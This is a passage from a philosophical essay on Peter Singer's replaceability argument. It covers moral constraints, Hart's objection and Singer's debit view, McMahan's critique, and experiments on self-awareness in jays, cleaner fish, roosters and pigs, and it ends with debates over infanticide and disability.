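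None of this shows that people accept the replaceability argument. In the vaccine dilemma, the 100 pigs already exist and will die without help, so even a defender of the prior existence view could consistently approve of the sacrifice while objecting to killing one healthy pig to make room for a piglet not yet conceived. The question about whether a pig can easily be replaced is closer to the argument, but it did not mention killing, and participants may have been thinking of a farmer who sells one pig and buys another.

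The findings also cannot settle which theory is true. Kahane and Caviola (2022) acknowledge this in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, but they argue that Nozick's division loses its main support if most people do not find it intuitive. Graded constraints would then gain that support, but only provisionally, since an intuition loses authority if it comes from a discredited source such as bias in favour of one's own species. Responses also varied widely. In a shorter version of the dilemma, 51% of participants said it was right to kill ten humans to save 100, so belief in a firm constraint against killing people is far from universal. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), Kahane had already warned against reading a utilitarian theory into such answers, which he thought reflected ordinary moral concerns.

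### Whether constraints have a rationale

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, have an older objection to constraints. A constraint against killing forbids killing one person even to prevent five other killings. If killing is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid the act that would result in the fewest killings. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that nobody had found a satisfactory rationale for such constraints.

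Defenders often appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not compensate another. Chappell agrees that people are separate but denies that this supports constraints. He argues that we can value everyone separately and still make trade-offs between them, with regret. If separateness just means a right never to be sacrificed, it restates the constraint without explaining it. In a later essay, *Separate people have independent value*, he argues that a view fully respects people's separateness only if it holds that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. On this view, Regan's refusal to count a million dogs against four people seems to fail to give each additional dog proper weight.

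A defender can answer that a constraint reflects what people are entitled to do to one another, and is not a device for minimizing killings. If you could permissibly kill one person to save five, then each of us would be someone whom others may kill to save enough others. This explains what a constraint protects, but a consequentialist will ask why being safe from sacrifice matters more than being rescued. That question is hard to answer without relying on the intuition that the constraint was meant to explain.

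Consequentialists can also explain why constraints seem so compelling. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* argues that there are good consequentialist reasons to behave as if constraints existed, but that many of them hold only in human society. Kahane and Caviola mention evidence that people place less value on social partners who would sacrifice one person for several. They suggest testing whether constraints are weaker for animals because willingness to harm an animal reveals less about how someone will treat other people. If so, constraints may seem compelling because they are socially useful. But Knutsson's reply to Hare applies here too, since a rule justified only by its usefulness gives no protection when breaking it would do more good.

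The puzzle about constraints is less troubling for replacement than for rescue. When you refuse to kill one person to save five, five people die who had as strong a claim to live as the one you spared. When you refuse to kill the woman of 40, nobody dies, and the child who would have replaced her never exists and has no claim that you have failed to meet. A total utilitarian can still object that the world contains less happiness than it could have, but this objection assumes that new happiness can make up for her death, which defenders of the constraint deny.

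## Whether new desires can make up for a frustrated desire to live

As a preference utilitarian, Singer thought a person's desire to go on living was enough to protect them from being replaceable, without adding moral constraints on killing, because creating a child with new desires does nothing to satisfy that desire. H. L. A. Hart challenged this in "Death and Utility", a review of the first edition of Singer's *Practical Ethics* published in *The New York Review of Books* in May 1980.

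### Hart's objection

Hart pointed out that preference utilitarians try to maximize the overall satisfaction of desires, just as classical utilitarians try to maximize happiness. They must therefore allow other people's desires to outweigh one person's desire to live. In a passage that Singer quotes, Hart asked why "new preferences created to take their place" could not outweigh it as well.

Suppose the desires that the woman of 40 has for the future, including her desire to go on living, have a combined strength of 10, and she will satisfy all of them if nobody kills her. If somebody does kill her, a child will come to exist who will satisfy desires that also have a combined strength of 10. The total of satisfied desires is 10 either way. If a frustrated desire also counts as a loss, killing her gives −10 for the woman and +10 for the child, a total of 0, which is worse than the 10 from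 sparing her. But on this way of counting, killing her would be as good as sparing her if it led to two such children, and better if it led to three.

Singer could not answer just by saying that people strongly want to live. The child will grow up wanting to live just as much, so a stronger desire increases both the loss from killing and the gain from creating the child. He needed a reason to think that satisfying the child's desires would not count as a gain.

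### Thirst and the moral ledger

In his reply, Singer distinguishes satisfying a desire that somebody already has from what he calls a "package deal", in which we create a desire and then satisfy it. He compares them by imagining himself in another person's position. If he imagines having an unsatisfied desire, he wants to satisfy it, since that is what it means to have a desire. But whether he would like to acquire a new desire and then satisfy it depends on the desire.

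Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a desire is in itself neither good nor bad. Nobody gets thirsty on purpose just because there is plenty of water to drink. People do walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, and some take supposed aphrodisiacs, but they do this for the sake of a pleasure they already want. The philosopher Jean Kazez illustrates the idea in a blog post, *empty universe* (2011), with the example of somebody who tricks you into a strong desire for marshmallows and then lets you eat lots of them. Kazez doubts that satisfying the desire does you any good.

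This reasoning underlies the debit view, which Singer pictures as a moral ledger where satisfying a desire cancels a debit without adding a credit. The woman's desires are already in the ledger when somebody considers killing her.

| | The woman's desires | The child's desires | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody kills the woman | −10 + 10 | no child, no entry | 0 |
| Somebody kills her and creates the child | −10 | −10 + 10 | −10 |

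Even if the child gets everything it ever wants, the balance is still negative, and creating a thousand such children wouldn't change it. If the debit view is correct, the answer to Hart's question is that new desires never produce a surplus that could outweigh the frustrated desire to live.

The view also implies the conclusions Singer wants about future people. Each of Parfit's two women needlessly has a child who will probably leave a larger debit than the child she could have had. Business As Usual likewise leaves larger debits than Sustainability.

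In a note to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson discusses Singer's remark that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. Persson thinks this sounds like classical utilitarianism and is hard to reconcile with the ledger. If the whole experience is what matters, an appetite followed by a delicious dinner should leave a credit, and a child who will have many such experiences should leave a large one.

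In the third edition, Singer measures the desirability of the experience against "other longstanding preferences we may have". This gives him a reply to Persson, since the walk before dinner is worthwhile only because the walker already wants the pleasure of eating. But the reply works only for people who already exist. A child not yet conceived has no longstanding preferences, so Singer's test cannot show whether new desires would benefit or burden the child. Singer nevertheless assigns these desires a value of zero. Persson would presumably object, since he holds that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person than a good life.

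### Why the ledger counts against having children

No real child satisfies every desire, as the child in the table does, so even a happy life leaves a small debit. Singer concluded from this that it would have been better "if none of us had been born!"

Singer did not dismiss this as too absurd to consider. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer believed that we are always striving for something, and that getting it brings only brief relief before new desires appear. Singer finds similar ideas in some strands of Buddhist thought. He also discusses David Benatar, who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence harms people in a way that the good things in their lives do not make up for. One of Benatar's arguments, which resembles the debit view, starts from the claim that having an unfulfilled desire is a bad state to be in, and that we spend most of our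 lives in it.

The ledger may come out better if the woman of 40 is killed, even if nobody replaces her. If she lives for another 40 years, she will form new desires and fail to satisfy some of them, and she may still want to go on living when she dies at 80. Suppose these frustrated desires add up to 12. Sparing her then leaves a balance of −12, while killing her leaves −10. A defender could avoid this result by ignoring desires the woman has not yet formed, but the debit view counts a child's future desires against creating the child, and it is hard to see why an adult's future desires should not count too.

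In the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer considered whether a person's debits could be cleared by a minimum level of satisfaction, without the person getting everything they want. He suggested the level at which the person would no longer consider life worth living, though he admitted that this seemed a little ad hoc. This minimum would make having a happy child neutral again, but it might also make killing the woman neutral. If she has satisfied most of her desires by the age of 40, she may already have passed the minimum, so her death would leave no debit.

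In the third edition, Singer tests the debit view by extending his climate example to a case he calls Party & Go. Everyone now alive agrees to be sterilized and to use energy even more wastefully than under Business As Usual. They enjoy themselves, nobody minds being part of the last generation, and no animals are worse off. The debit view seems to recommend this, since it avoids all the debits that later generations would leave. Singer recognizes that many people would count this against the debit view, and therefore against his argument that persons are not replaceable.

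### Three universes

His solution was to argue that desires are not the only source of value. He asks readers to compare a Nonsentient Universe, in which nothing ever feels anything, with a Peopled Universe of several billion self-aware beings. The people in the second universe have love, friendship, children, and meaningful work. They make discoveries, protect their forests, and write music as good as Mozart's. But they are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires.

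Kazez ranks these two universes and the Happy Sheep Universe, whose only sentient inhabitants are contented sheep, as a preference utilitarian would. If satisfied desires count as credits, the Peopled Universe ranks above the Happy Sheep Universe, because sheep can have fewer preferences than people, and the empty universe comes last. On the debit view, the empty universe comes first, because the other two contain uncancelled debits. The Happy Sheep Universe would presumably come second, since sheep want less than people and are less often disappointed.

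Singer ranks both inhabited universes above the empty one because they contain value that does not depend on preferences. The Peopled Universe is better than the empty one if this value exceeds its debits. Singer can reject Party & Go on the same basis if future lives would be good enough. He adds that the Peopled Universe is not our own universe, which may contain more misery than happiness.

Some people told Singer that an empty universe is neither better nor worse than any other, because no scale of value applies to it. He replies with a Hellish Universe, inhabited only by small children who suffer agonizing pain for several years and then die. The same people agreed that this universe was worse than an empty one, so they did make the comparison. He also imagines a series of universes with less and less sentience, ending with one in which the only sentience is a shrimp's single flash of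 consciousness. It would be odd if we could rank that universe but not one without the shrimp. These examples are good evidence that we can compare an empty universe with others, but they do not show that a happy universe is better than an empty one, since a defender of the debit view also thinks the Hellish Universe is worse than an empty one.

A commentator in the online discussion of Singer's chapter objected that no value exists independently of preferences, so someone who would rather have an empty universe has strange preferences but has not made a mistake. In a reply on the National Humanities Center website (2011), Singer said that whether people can be factually wrong about such matters was too big a question to answer there. He recommended Parfit's then-forthcoming book *On What Matters*, which argues that they can. The repair therefore depends on a view about the nature of ethics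 that Singer had not yet defended.

### Two values without a rate of exchange

By making this repair, Singer also gave up one of the main attractions of utilitarianism, which is that a theory with only one value needs no rule for weighing different values against each other.

The result depends on the rate of exchange between frustrated desires and preference-independent value. Suppose that the woman's 40 remaining years contain 40 units of preference-independent value, that the child's 80 years would contain 80, and that each unit of frustrated desire cancels 10 units of this value. The child would leave unsatisfied desires of strength 1, so having the child without killing anyone adds 80 and subtracts 10, a gain of 70. Killing the woman removes the 40 units in her lost years and subtracts another 100 for her frustrated desires, which have strength 10. Replacing her with the child therefore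 produces a net loss of 70. At this rate, Singer gets both verdicts he wanted, that having a happy child is good and that replacing an adult with one is bad.

At a rate of 2, the child adds 78 and the woman's death subtracts only 60, so replacing her is an improvement. At a rate of 100, having the child is a net loss of 20, so people should stop having children. Singer gives no reason for choosing a rate in between. Even at a rate of 10, three children would make up for the woman's death. McMahan argues that replacement by large numbers can be ruled out only if no amount of preference-independent value can outweigh a desire, which would make having children wrong.

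This also clarifies what Singer conceded when he told Leslie Francis in 2011 that credits can outweigh debits. On the debit view, satisfying a new desire creates no credit, so any credits must come from value that doesn't depend on preferences. The view therefore rules out replacing old desires with new ones, but not with new pleasure.

McMahan adds that the mixed theory conflicts with Parfit's treatment of Same Number Choices, which Singer had used to support replaceability. Suppose you can either give an existing adult a benefit she wants or ensure that the next person to exist is someone whose life will be better by the same amount. Parfit thinks you have equally strong reasons to do either. Singer has to say the reason to help the adult is stronger, because she wants the benefit. He could still hold that Parfit's two women act equally wrongly, since a three-month-old fetus has no desires.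 But he could no longer rely on Parfit's general claim that benefits to existing and future people matter equally.

### Desires that give a reason to live

McMahan thinks his objections to the debit view itself are decisive. One draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire matters only if the person who has it will stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, since wanting a drink doesn't give anyone a reason to go on living. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up, does give a person a reason to stay alive. McMahan accepts that the debit view fits conditional desires, but he thinks any plausible preference utilitarianism must treat creating and satisfying categorical desires as a positive good.

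Singer has a partial answer. Acquiring a desire can give someone a reason to live without making her better off. A man who becomes obsessed with avenging an insult may live for nothing else, but he doesn't seem to gain anything from the obsession, even if he gets his revenge. McMahan also observes that a drink can be intensely pleasurable to someone who is dehydrated enough. Singer can count that pleasure as preference-independent value.

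But Williams's distinction also reveals a gap in the argument from thirst. Death ends thirst, so if a thirsty man dies painlessly, we may regret his death but not that he missed his drink. If the woman's desires were like thirst, killing her would cancel the debit. Her death leaves a debit only if her desires are categorical and still matter after she is gone. Since the child will grow up to have categorical desires too, the example of thirst cannot show that satisfying them would be worth nothing. Singer would need a separate argument about categorical desires, such as those involving novels and daughters, and he does not give one.

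McMahan objects more generally that the debit view leaves no positive good in a theory based on desires. People begin life with no desires, acquire conditional ones, and develop categorical ones only as they mature. If satisfying a desire only brought them back to zero, they could be badly off or neutral but never well off. Since everyone has some frustrated desires, no life would be worth living. McMahan concludes that satisfying a desire must be a positive good for the person who has it, and that the same should be true for a person someone creates.

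Singer can deny that every life is bad because he accepts preference-independent value. The good in a life comes from its pleasure, love and knowledge, even if satisfied desires contribute nothing. This is a fair answer, but it gives a strange account of what the woman loses when she dies. Everything good in her future is impersonal value, which a new life can also supply. Her desires make it worse to deprive her of that future, even though satisfying them would have added nothing to its value.

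McMahan also argues that people need to keep forming new desires. A woman who finishes her novel has satisfied one of the desires that gave her a reason to live, and her life will go badly if she never develops another. Singer could reply that she already wants to keep having a good life and a new project serves this older desire. McMahan asks what a good life could consist of, on the debit view, except satisfying the particular desires she already has. He also asks why she would want new ones if satisfying them did her no good and she risked disappointment.

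He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of what one wants is "an indispensable part of happiness". Singer can agree with Russell, because happiness has value that doesn't depend on preferences, and striving may help cause it. But if the woman's new project is good for her only because it makes her happy, Singer is relying on hedonism to explain most of what makes her life go well.

A discussion post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, offers some support for Singer by considering replacement within a single life. It describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but give them greater lifetime well-being. If new satisfactions fully made up for old attachments, the person ought to take it. The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who prefers to honour the attachments they already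 have.

McMahan can explain this without the debit view. He holds that new desires improve a person's life only if enough psychological continuity remains, and the pill destroys much of it. He says no such condition applies to creating a new person, who has no earlier self to lose. The pill therefore illustrates what the woman would lose, but it does not show that the child would gain nothing.

Singer could perhaps best respond to McMahan by abandoning the debit view and adopting the theory McMahan sketches for him. That theory counts satisfied desires as good only for those who will exist whatever we choose, so the woman's next project would count in her favour and the child's future projects would not count against her.

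This theory resembles Singer's 1979 compromise, except that it applies the prior existence view to desires and the total view to pleasure and pain. It answers Hart's objection without implying that satisfied desires are worthless. Like the theory it replaces, it still allows enough new pleasure to outweigh the woman's death.

### Strong desires on both sides

Hart assumes in his question that existing people's desires can outweigh someone's desire to live, and Singer never denied this. In *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, Zuolo (2016) argues that this possibility undermines Singer's protection of persons even without replacement. He focuses on the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, which he considers the most coherent version of Singer's argument from preferences. He argues that Singer cannot rule out a case in which one self-conscious being can satisfy its stronger preferences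 only by killing another.

Suppose a man has a desire of strength 12 that he can satisfy only by killing the woman, whose desires for the future have a strength of 10. On the debit view, his frustrated desire counts as −12 if he spares her, and hers count as −10 if he kills her, so the view favours killing her. The self-consciousness that enables the woman to want a long future also enables the man to have ambitions strong enough to outweigh her desires.

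Singer could answer that few people want anything as much as others want to live, and that murder frightens everyone who hears about it. Zuolo objects that the point about fear doesn't apply to secret killings, which have long been a problem for utilitarians. The rarity of such strong desires is a better reply when there is one killer than when there is a group, because the weaker desires of several people could together outweigh the woman's desire to live.

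On the debit view, the desires of existing people could also make the woman replaceable. Suppose some couples on a crowded island badly want a child, but there is room for one only if the woman dies. The debit view gives no weight to the satisfactions the child would have, but it gives full weight to the couples' desire for a child because that desire already exists. Singer's answer to Hart therefore leaves open the possibility that the couples' desires can outweigh the woman's desire to live.

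Zuolo also quotes Suzanne Uniacke on the objection that killing prevents people from satisfying their desires in the future. The strength of a desire supports this objection only if the person would have satisfied it. For example, killing a swimmer who wants above all to win an Olympic medal, but never will, does not deprive her of a medal and may spare her a bitter disappointment. On this account, a person's strongest desires can count in favour of killing that person.

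The debit view is slightly less alarming here, since the swimmer's ambition leaves the same debit whether she dies now or lives and fails. But that also means her ambition is no reason to spare her, so the reasons must come from her desire to live and any other desires she has and would have fulfilled.

### Whether satisfaction is good in itself

Settling the dispute between Hart and Singer requires knowing whether satisfying a desire is good in itself or merely removes a lack. This is difficult to test because satisfaction usually brings pleasure. Suppose two brothers enjoy their lives equally and die with no desire unsatisfied, but one wanted very little and the other wanted a great deal. If satisfaction is good in itself, the second brother had a better life. Many people would probably say he did, but they may be thinking of his friendships or achievements, which Singer can count separately.

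A purer test needs a desire whose satisfaction brings nothing else. Suppose a woman wants it to rain tomorrow on a distant planet, and she will never find out whether it does. If it rains, it is hard to believe that anything good has happened to her, which supports Singer. But if it stays dry, it is equally hard to believe that anything bad has happened to her. This is awkward for Singer, because he needs the frustration of a person's desires to be bad for her even if she is killed in her sleep and never finds out.

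He could object that the weather on another planet is too trivial to matter. But suppose a mother dies hoping that her young children will flourish. Most people would find it easier to believe that it is bad for her if the children fare badly. They must then decide whether it is good for her if the children do well, or merely not bad. Someone who thinks it is good for her has little reason to deny that satisfying a new person's deepest desires is also a gain, and can resist Hart's conclusion only by refusing to count that gain as a reason to create anyone. Someone who thinks it is merely not bad can keep Singer's ledger, but needs something other than satisfied desires to explain why having children is not wrong.

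## Which beings are self-conscious enough to be protected

A farmer who sides with Singer against Hart still has to find out whether his hens want to go on living. This is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because hens can't tell us what they want for the future. Researchers have mostly studied abilities that are easier to observe.

### Recognizing oneself, planning, and wanting to live

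"Self-consciousness" can refer to three different abilities. An animal may recognize itself, telling its own body or reflection from another animal's. It may plan, acting now to meet a need it will have later. Or it may want to go on living. Singer's argument that persons are irreplaceable depends on the desire to live and on other desires about the future that death would thwart. Recognition and planning matter to his argument mainly as evidence that an animal could have such desires, since an animal with no idea of itself or of the future could hardly want a longer life.

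Humans can have some of these abilities without others. People with the neurological condition prosopagnosia cannot recognize faces, including their own. They fail the standard mirror test, but *The Self Course* points out that their self-awareness is intact. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, amnesic patients who cannot remember their past also cannot think about their future, but such a patient may still recognize his own face. A suicidal woman may recognize herself and plan carefully while having no wish to live.

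Singer's theory can protect her. In the 2011 online discussion of his chapter, Singer explained that he counted the desires people would have if they were fully informed and thinking calmly. In that state, she might well want to live. It is unclear why hens should be treated differently. If a hen could understand how many pleasant years death would deprive her of, she would presumably want to avoid it. To maintain that hens are replaceable, Singer has to count only the desires a being could form with the kind of mind it has, so he needs to know what kind of mind that is.

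### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

The best-known evidence of planning in birds comes from California scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that Raby and colleagues published in 2007. In the first, each jay spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. For the first two hours of the day, one compartment had food and the other had none. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, the researchers let them hide food in both compartments for the first and only time. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the eight jays hid an average of about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5 in the other. In the second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the mornings,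 and the birds preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked.

The jays had not hidden food in this experiment before, so they cannot have been repeating a behavior that had already been rewarded there. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation than planning. Jays may just tend to store a food where they have not found it before. A bird that spreads its stores widely is less likely to lose everything to one thief, and it can spread them without thinking about the future.

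Amodio and colleagues devised a test to separate the two explanations and ran it twice, with nine and then eight Eurasian jays. In the simpler version, the birds visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, and the researchers provided food every other day. A compartment that had been empty on two of a bird's three visits was therefore due to have food on the next. A bird that makes up for past shortages should store food there, whereas a bird that plans ahead should store it elsewhere. The jays did neither and spread their food evenly.

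This weakens the case for planning less than it might seem, because a jay had to keep track of two overlapping cycles to know what would happen the next day, which many people would fail to do. But it leaves the 2007 results without a confirmed explanation. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* adds that Canada jays do not store food for the next morning as scrub-jays do, and that some other findings in this field have failed to replicate.

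Other experiments tested whether jays can provide for a desire they do not currently feel. Researchers fed them one food until they lost interest in it, but the birds still stored it if it was the one they would lack later. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*.

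Singer also supposes that merely conscious beings wake with no awareness of having existed before. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, describes a classic experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson that bears on this. Scrub-jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but they learned that worms go bad. When they searched for food they had hidden, they favoured the places where they had put worms much more after four hours than after 124 hours. So they kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, over several nights.

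Zentall warns that a jay could know all this without remembering the event itself, just as he knows when and where people signed the Declaration of Independence without remembering the signing. He thinks an animal gives better evidence of remembering an event if it can answer an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorize. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. The researchers then presented the two lights without warning during a different task. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. When the food or its absence was itself unexpected, they were right more than 80% of the time. But the lights appeared immediately afterward, so the pigeons needed to remember only the last few moments, not the previous day.

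### Fish and roosters at the mirror

In the mark test, researchers put a mark on a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror and watch whether it tries to remove the mark. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* lists pigs, dogs, cats and monkeys among the many animals that have failed it. Strict critics accept only the evidence for chimpanzees and, less firmly, orangutans.

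The most surprising candidate is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports an experiment in which ten wrasse had a mark resembling a parasite on their throats. All ten scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing themselves in a mirror, and none did so before the mirror was visible. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* describes a related test in which wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of themselves as well as photographs of strangers. After passing the mark test, they were significantly less aggressive towards their own picture.

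In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse before any of them had seen a mirror. Seven began by attacking their reflections. All nine then made unusual movements in front of the mirror, apparently to check whether the reflection moved with them, and six tried to scrape off the mark within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues argue that the fish did this too quickly to have gained a sense of self from the mirror, so they must already have had one.

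A more modest explanation is that a wrasse learns that the movements in the mirror match its own, and so works out that the mark is on its own throat. It could do this without thinking of itself as an individual with a life. *The Self Course* also criticizes inferring self-awareness from self-recognition. Failing the mark test is just as hard to interpret. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* mentions a study in rural Kenya in which only 2 of 82 children passed, and nobody concludes that the other 80 lacked self-awareness.

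Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, tried a test meant to suit chickens better. A rooster that sees a hawk often gives an alarm call if it has a companion but tends to keep quiet when alone. The researchers tested 68 roosters by projecting a hawk's silhouette onto the ceiling three times in each of several situations. The 58 birds that faced the three main situations called an average of 0.29 times when alone, 0.43 times in front of a mirror and 1.33 times when they could see another rooster. When a second rooster was hidden behind the mirror, they called about as rarely as with the mirror alone, so the smell and sound of a companion were not enough to prompt more calls. Eighteen of the roosters also took the mark test, and none passed.

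The roosters evidently did not treat the reflection as a companion to warn. They may have recognized themselves, but Hillemacher and colleagues concede that the roosters may instead have seen a strange bird that copied every movement. Results from scrub-jays are similarly ambiguous, since the birds hide food in front of a mirror much as they do when alone.

Even if wrasse and roosters recognize themselves, this shows only that they know a certain body is theirs now. On Singer's argument, an animal must want something in the future to not be replaceable, and he considers it unclear whether any fish can consciously plan. A wrasse that passes the mark test could therefore still be replaceable on his theory, while a jay that plans for tomorrow might not be, even if it fails the test.

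### Pigs and the cow on her way to better grass

Pigs matter more to the argument than jays or wrasse because people breed them for slaughter. Donald Broom and two students at Cambridge let pigs spend five hours with a mirror, then put a bowl of food behind a barrier, where the pigs could see it only in the mirror. According to Live Science's *Pretty Smart, For a Swine*, seven of eight went around the barrier and found the bowl in 23 seconds on average. Nine of eleven pigs that had never seen a mirror looked for the food behind the mirror. The experienced pigs had learned to use a mirror to find food, which does not require them to recognize themselves in it.

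In *Step Aside! Assessing Body Awareness In Pigs Using A Body-As-An-Obstacle Task*, Brosche, McGetrick and Rault (2025) were the first to give farm animals a task in which the animal's own body is the obstacle. They tested 17 seven-week-old pigs. Such tasks test whether an animal can treat its body as another object in the world. This form of self-awareness is more practical than recognizing a reflection, but both concern only the present.

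Some evidence suggests that pigs look ahead. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* describes pigs that watched another pig find food and later copied it, but not when a third pig that might rob them was watching. *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding* reports that young pigs have waited at most 50 seconds for more food, although older pigs waited longer. Allegri cites a similar finding that chickens can learn to wait 22 seconds before pecking a button if waiting brings them more food.

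These horizons are so short that killing the animal a minute later would thwart little of what it wanted. However, such experiments measure self-control as well as foresight, and people who cannot resist a biscuit for a minute still plan for their old age.

In the 2011 discussion, Lori Gruen argued that any desire that takes time to satisfy gives an animal an interest in living at least that long, even if the animal has no concept of life or death. A cow setting off for greener grass may not look far ahead, but it has such an interest, as does a puppy that wants someone to cuddle it. Stephen Clark added that most complex animals are aware of where they are, who their companions are and what may happen next. He complained that philosophers repeat ancient stereotypes about animals instead of finding out what they are like. Singer replied that his own books cite many studies of animal behaviour.

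Gruen may well be right about the cow's desire, but it is unclear whether that desire gives the cow a reason to live. Her desire for grass seems conditional on her being alive, like thirst, so if she dies painlessly on the way to the grass, she no longer needs it. The same may be true of a jay's interest in tomorrow's breakfast. So even good evidence that an animal plans would not show that it has the kind of desire on which Singer bases his protection of persons.

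A sow about to give birth might be a better candidate. Allegri describes how sows leave the group, dig a hole and cover it with grass and small branches to make a nest. If a sow does this for the sake of her piglets, their safety could matter to her whether or not she lives to see it. But instinct could also produce nest building without any thought of piglets.

### Varner's near-persons

In *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012), the American philosopher Gary Varner, who developed Hare's utilitarianism, proposed a category of *near-persons* between persons and merely sentient animals. He reserved the word "person" for a being with a biographical sense of self, one that can think of its life as a story. He thought this required language and that humans were therefore probably the only persons. A near-person has no such story but has a robust, conscious sense of its own past and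 future, which merely sentient animals lack. Some animals that Singer would call persons are therefore only near-persons in Varner's terms.

A scrub-jay that remembers hiding worms last week and expects to be hungry tomorrow would fit well among Varner's near-persons, since it presumably has no idea of its life as a whole. Varner gave the lives of near-persons more weight than those of merely sentient animals and less than those of persons, so replacing the jay would be harder to justify than replacing an animal that lives entirely in the present, but easier to justify than replacing a human adult.

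Three categories fit the range of animal abilities better than a single dividing line does, although the middle category depends on the most disputed evidence. If jays spread their food around only out of habit, they may be merely sentient. Delon notes that both Varner and Singer accept that the harm of death may be a matter of degree. If so, the three categories are a convenient simplification, and some animals will fall between them.

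Farmers have to decide whether to kill animals before psychologists agree on which ones are self-conscious. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer thinks we should give an animal the benefit of the doubt if there is real doubt about whether it is a person, just as deer hunters don't shoot at something moving in the bushes if they can't tell whether it is a deer or another hunter. This rule is hard to apply because it is unclear how much doubt is enough. After the experiments on wrasse, there might be a little doubt about almost any vertebrate, and a farmer who took every such doubt seriously would have hardly any animals left to which the replaceability argument could apply.

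### Humans at a similar mental level

Newborn babies would fail all three tests. They don't recognize themselves in mirrors, which children in industrialized countries usually do by about 18 months. They also don't plan for tomorrow or have any conception of a life they could want to continue. Singer accepts that if animals with such minds are replaceable, so are humans with such minds.

He had long used the comparison to benefit animals. In the argument from marginal cases, as Allegri explains it, we ask whether we would treat humans with severe mental disabilities as we treat animals of the same mental level. Since we presumably would not, consistency requires us to treat the animals better. But someone who is sure that hens are replaceable could be just as consistent by concluding that some humans are too. In the 2011 discussion, R. G. Frey, who is sympathetic to utilitarianism, raised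 a similar problem. If killing is wrong only because of the victim's experiences and desires, it is hard to say why it would be wrong to kill someone whose brain injury has left them with neither, such as a person in a permanent vegetative state.

Singer's most controversial example in *Practical Ethics* is an infant with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly. His parents already have one child and planned to have two. Caring for him would leave them unable to cope with a third, but if he died, they would have another child, who would probably be healthier. Singer assumes that the boy's life would be worth living, so on the prior existence view, killing him is wrong unless it spares others a greater harm. On the total view, the later child's happier life outweighs the loss of the boy's, and killing him is right if it has no bad effects on anyone else.

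Like McMahan, Singer argued that people who accept such reasoning before birth have no good reason to abandon it at delivery. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and Helga Kuhse suggested that 28 days might pass after birth before an infant has the same right to life as others. That period ends long before infants pass the mirror test.

The total view's conclusion does not depend on disability. The same calculation would apply if a healthy baby with a miserable temperament kept its parents from having a happier child. Singer focused on disabled infants partly because parents who want a child rarely want to replace a healthy one.

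Disability advocates have been among Singer's fiercest critics. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer with a muscle-wasting disease who debated him at Princeton, wrote about their meetings in *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003). She argued that disabled people are not worse off in any meaningful sense, because too many other things affect how well a life goes. Other critics say that treating disabled infants as replaceable insults adults with the same disabilities by implying that their lives are worth less.

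Singer's theory at the time did not make disabled adults who want to live any more replaceable than other adults. He answered the charge that his view insulted disabled people with the example of thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took around 1960 and that caused many children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. People regarded this as a tragedy, withdrew the drug and demanded compensation. Singer argued that this reaction made sense only if they saw some reason to expect a disabled child's life to go worse.

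The haemophilia example is effective against the claim that disability never makes life harder, but it does not show that parents or doctors can predict how one infant's life will compare with that of a child who does not exist yet. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than people who have it do, and treatment for haemophilia has improved enormously since Singer first used the case in 1979. Errors in these predictions are especially serious because, on the total view, a slight difference between two good lives can be enough to justify a killing.

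Many people would say that killing the infant is wrong because he will become a person if others care for him. This reason does not apply to the clones in Singer's organ bank, who can never become persons. Clark thought it obvious that using the clones injures them, even though conceiving them does not. But if it injures them because they enjoy their lives and would otherwise have continued to do so, then killing a contented pig injures it for the same reason. The pig can also find food with a mirror and may hide what it knows from a thief, and the clones could do neither. On McMahan's graded account, the clone and the pig both have an interest in living, but a weak one.

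### Language models that report on themselves

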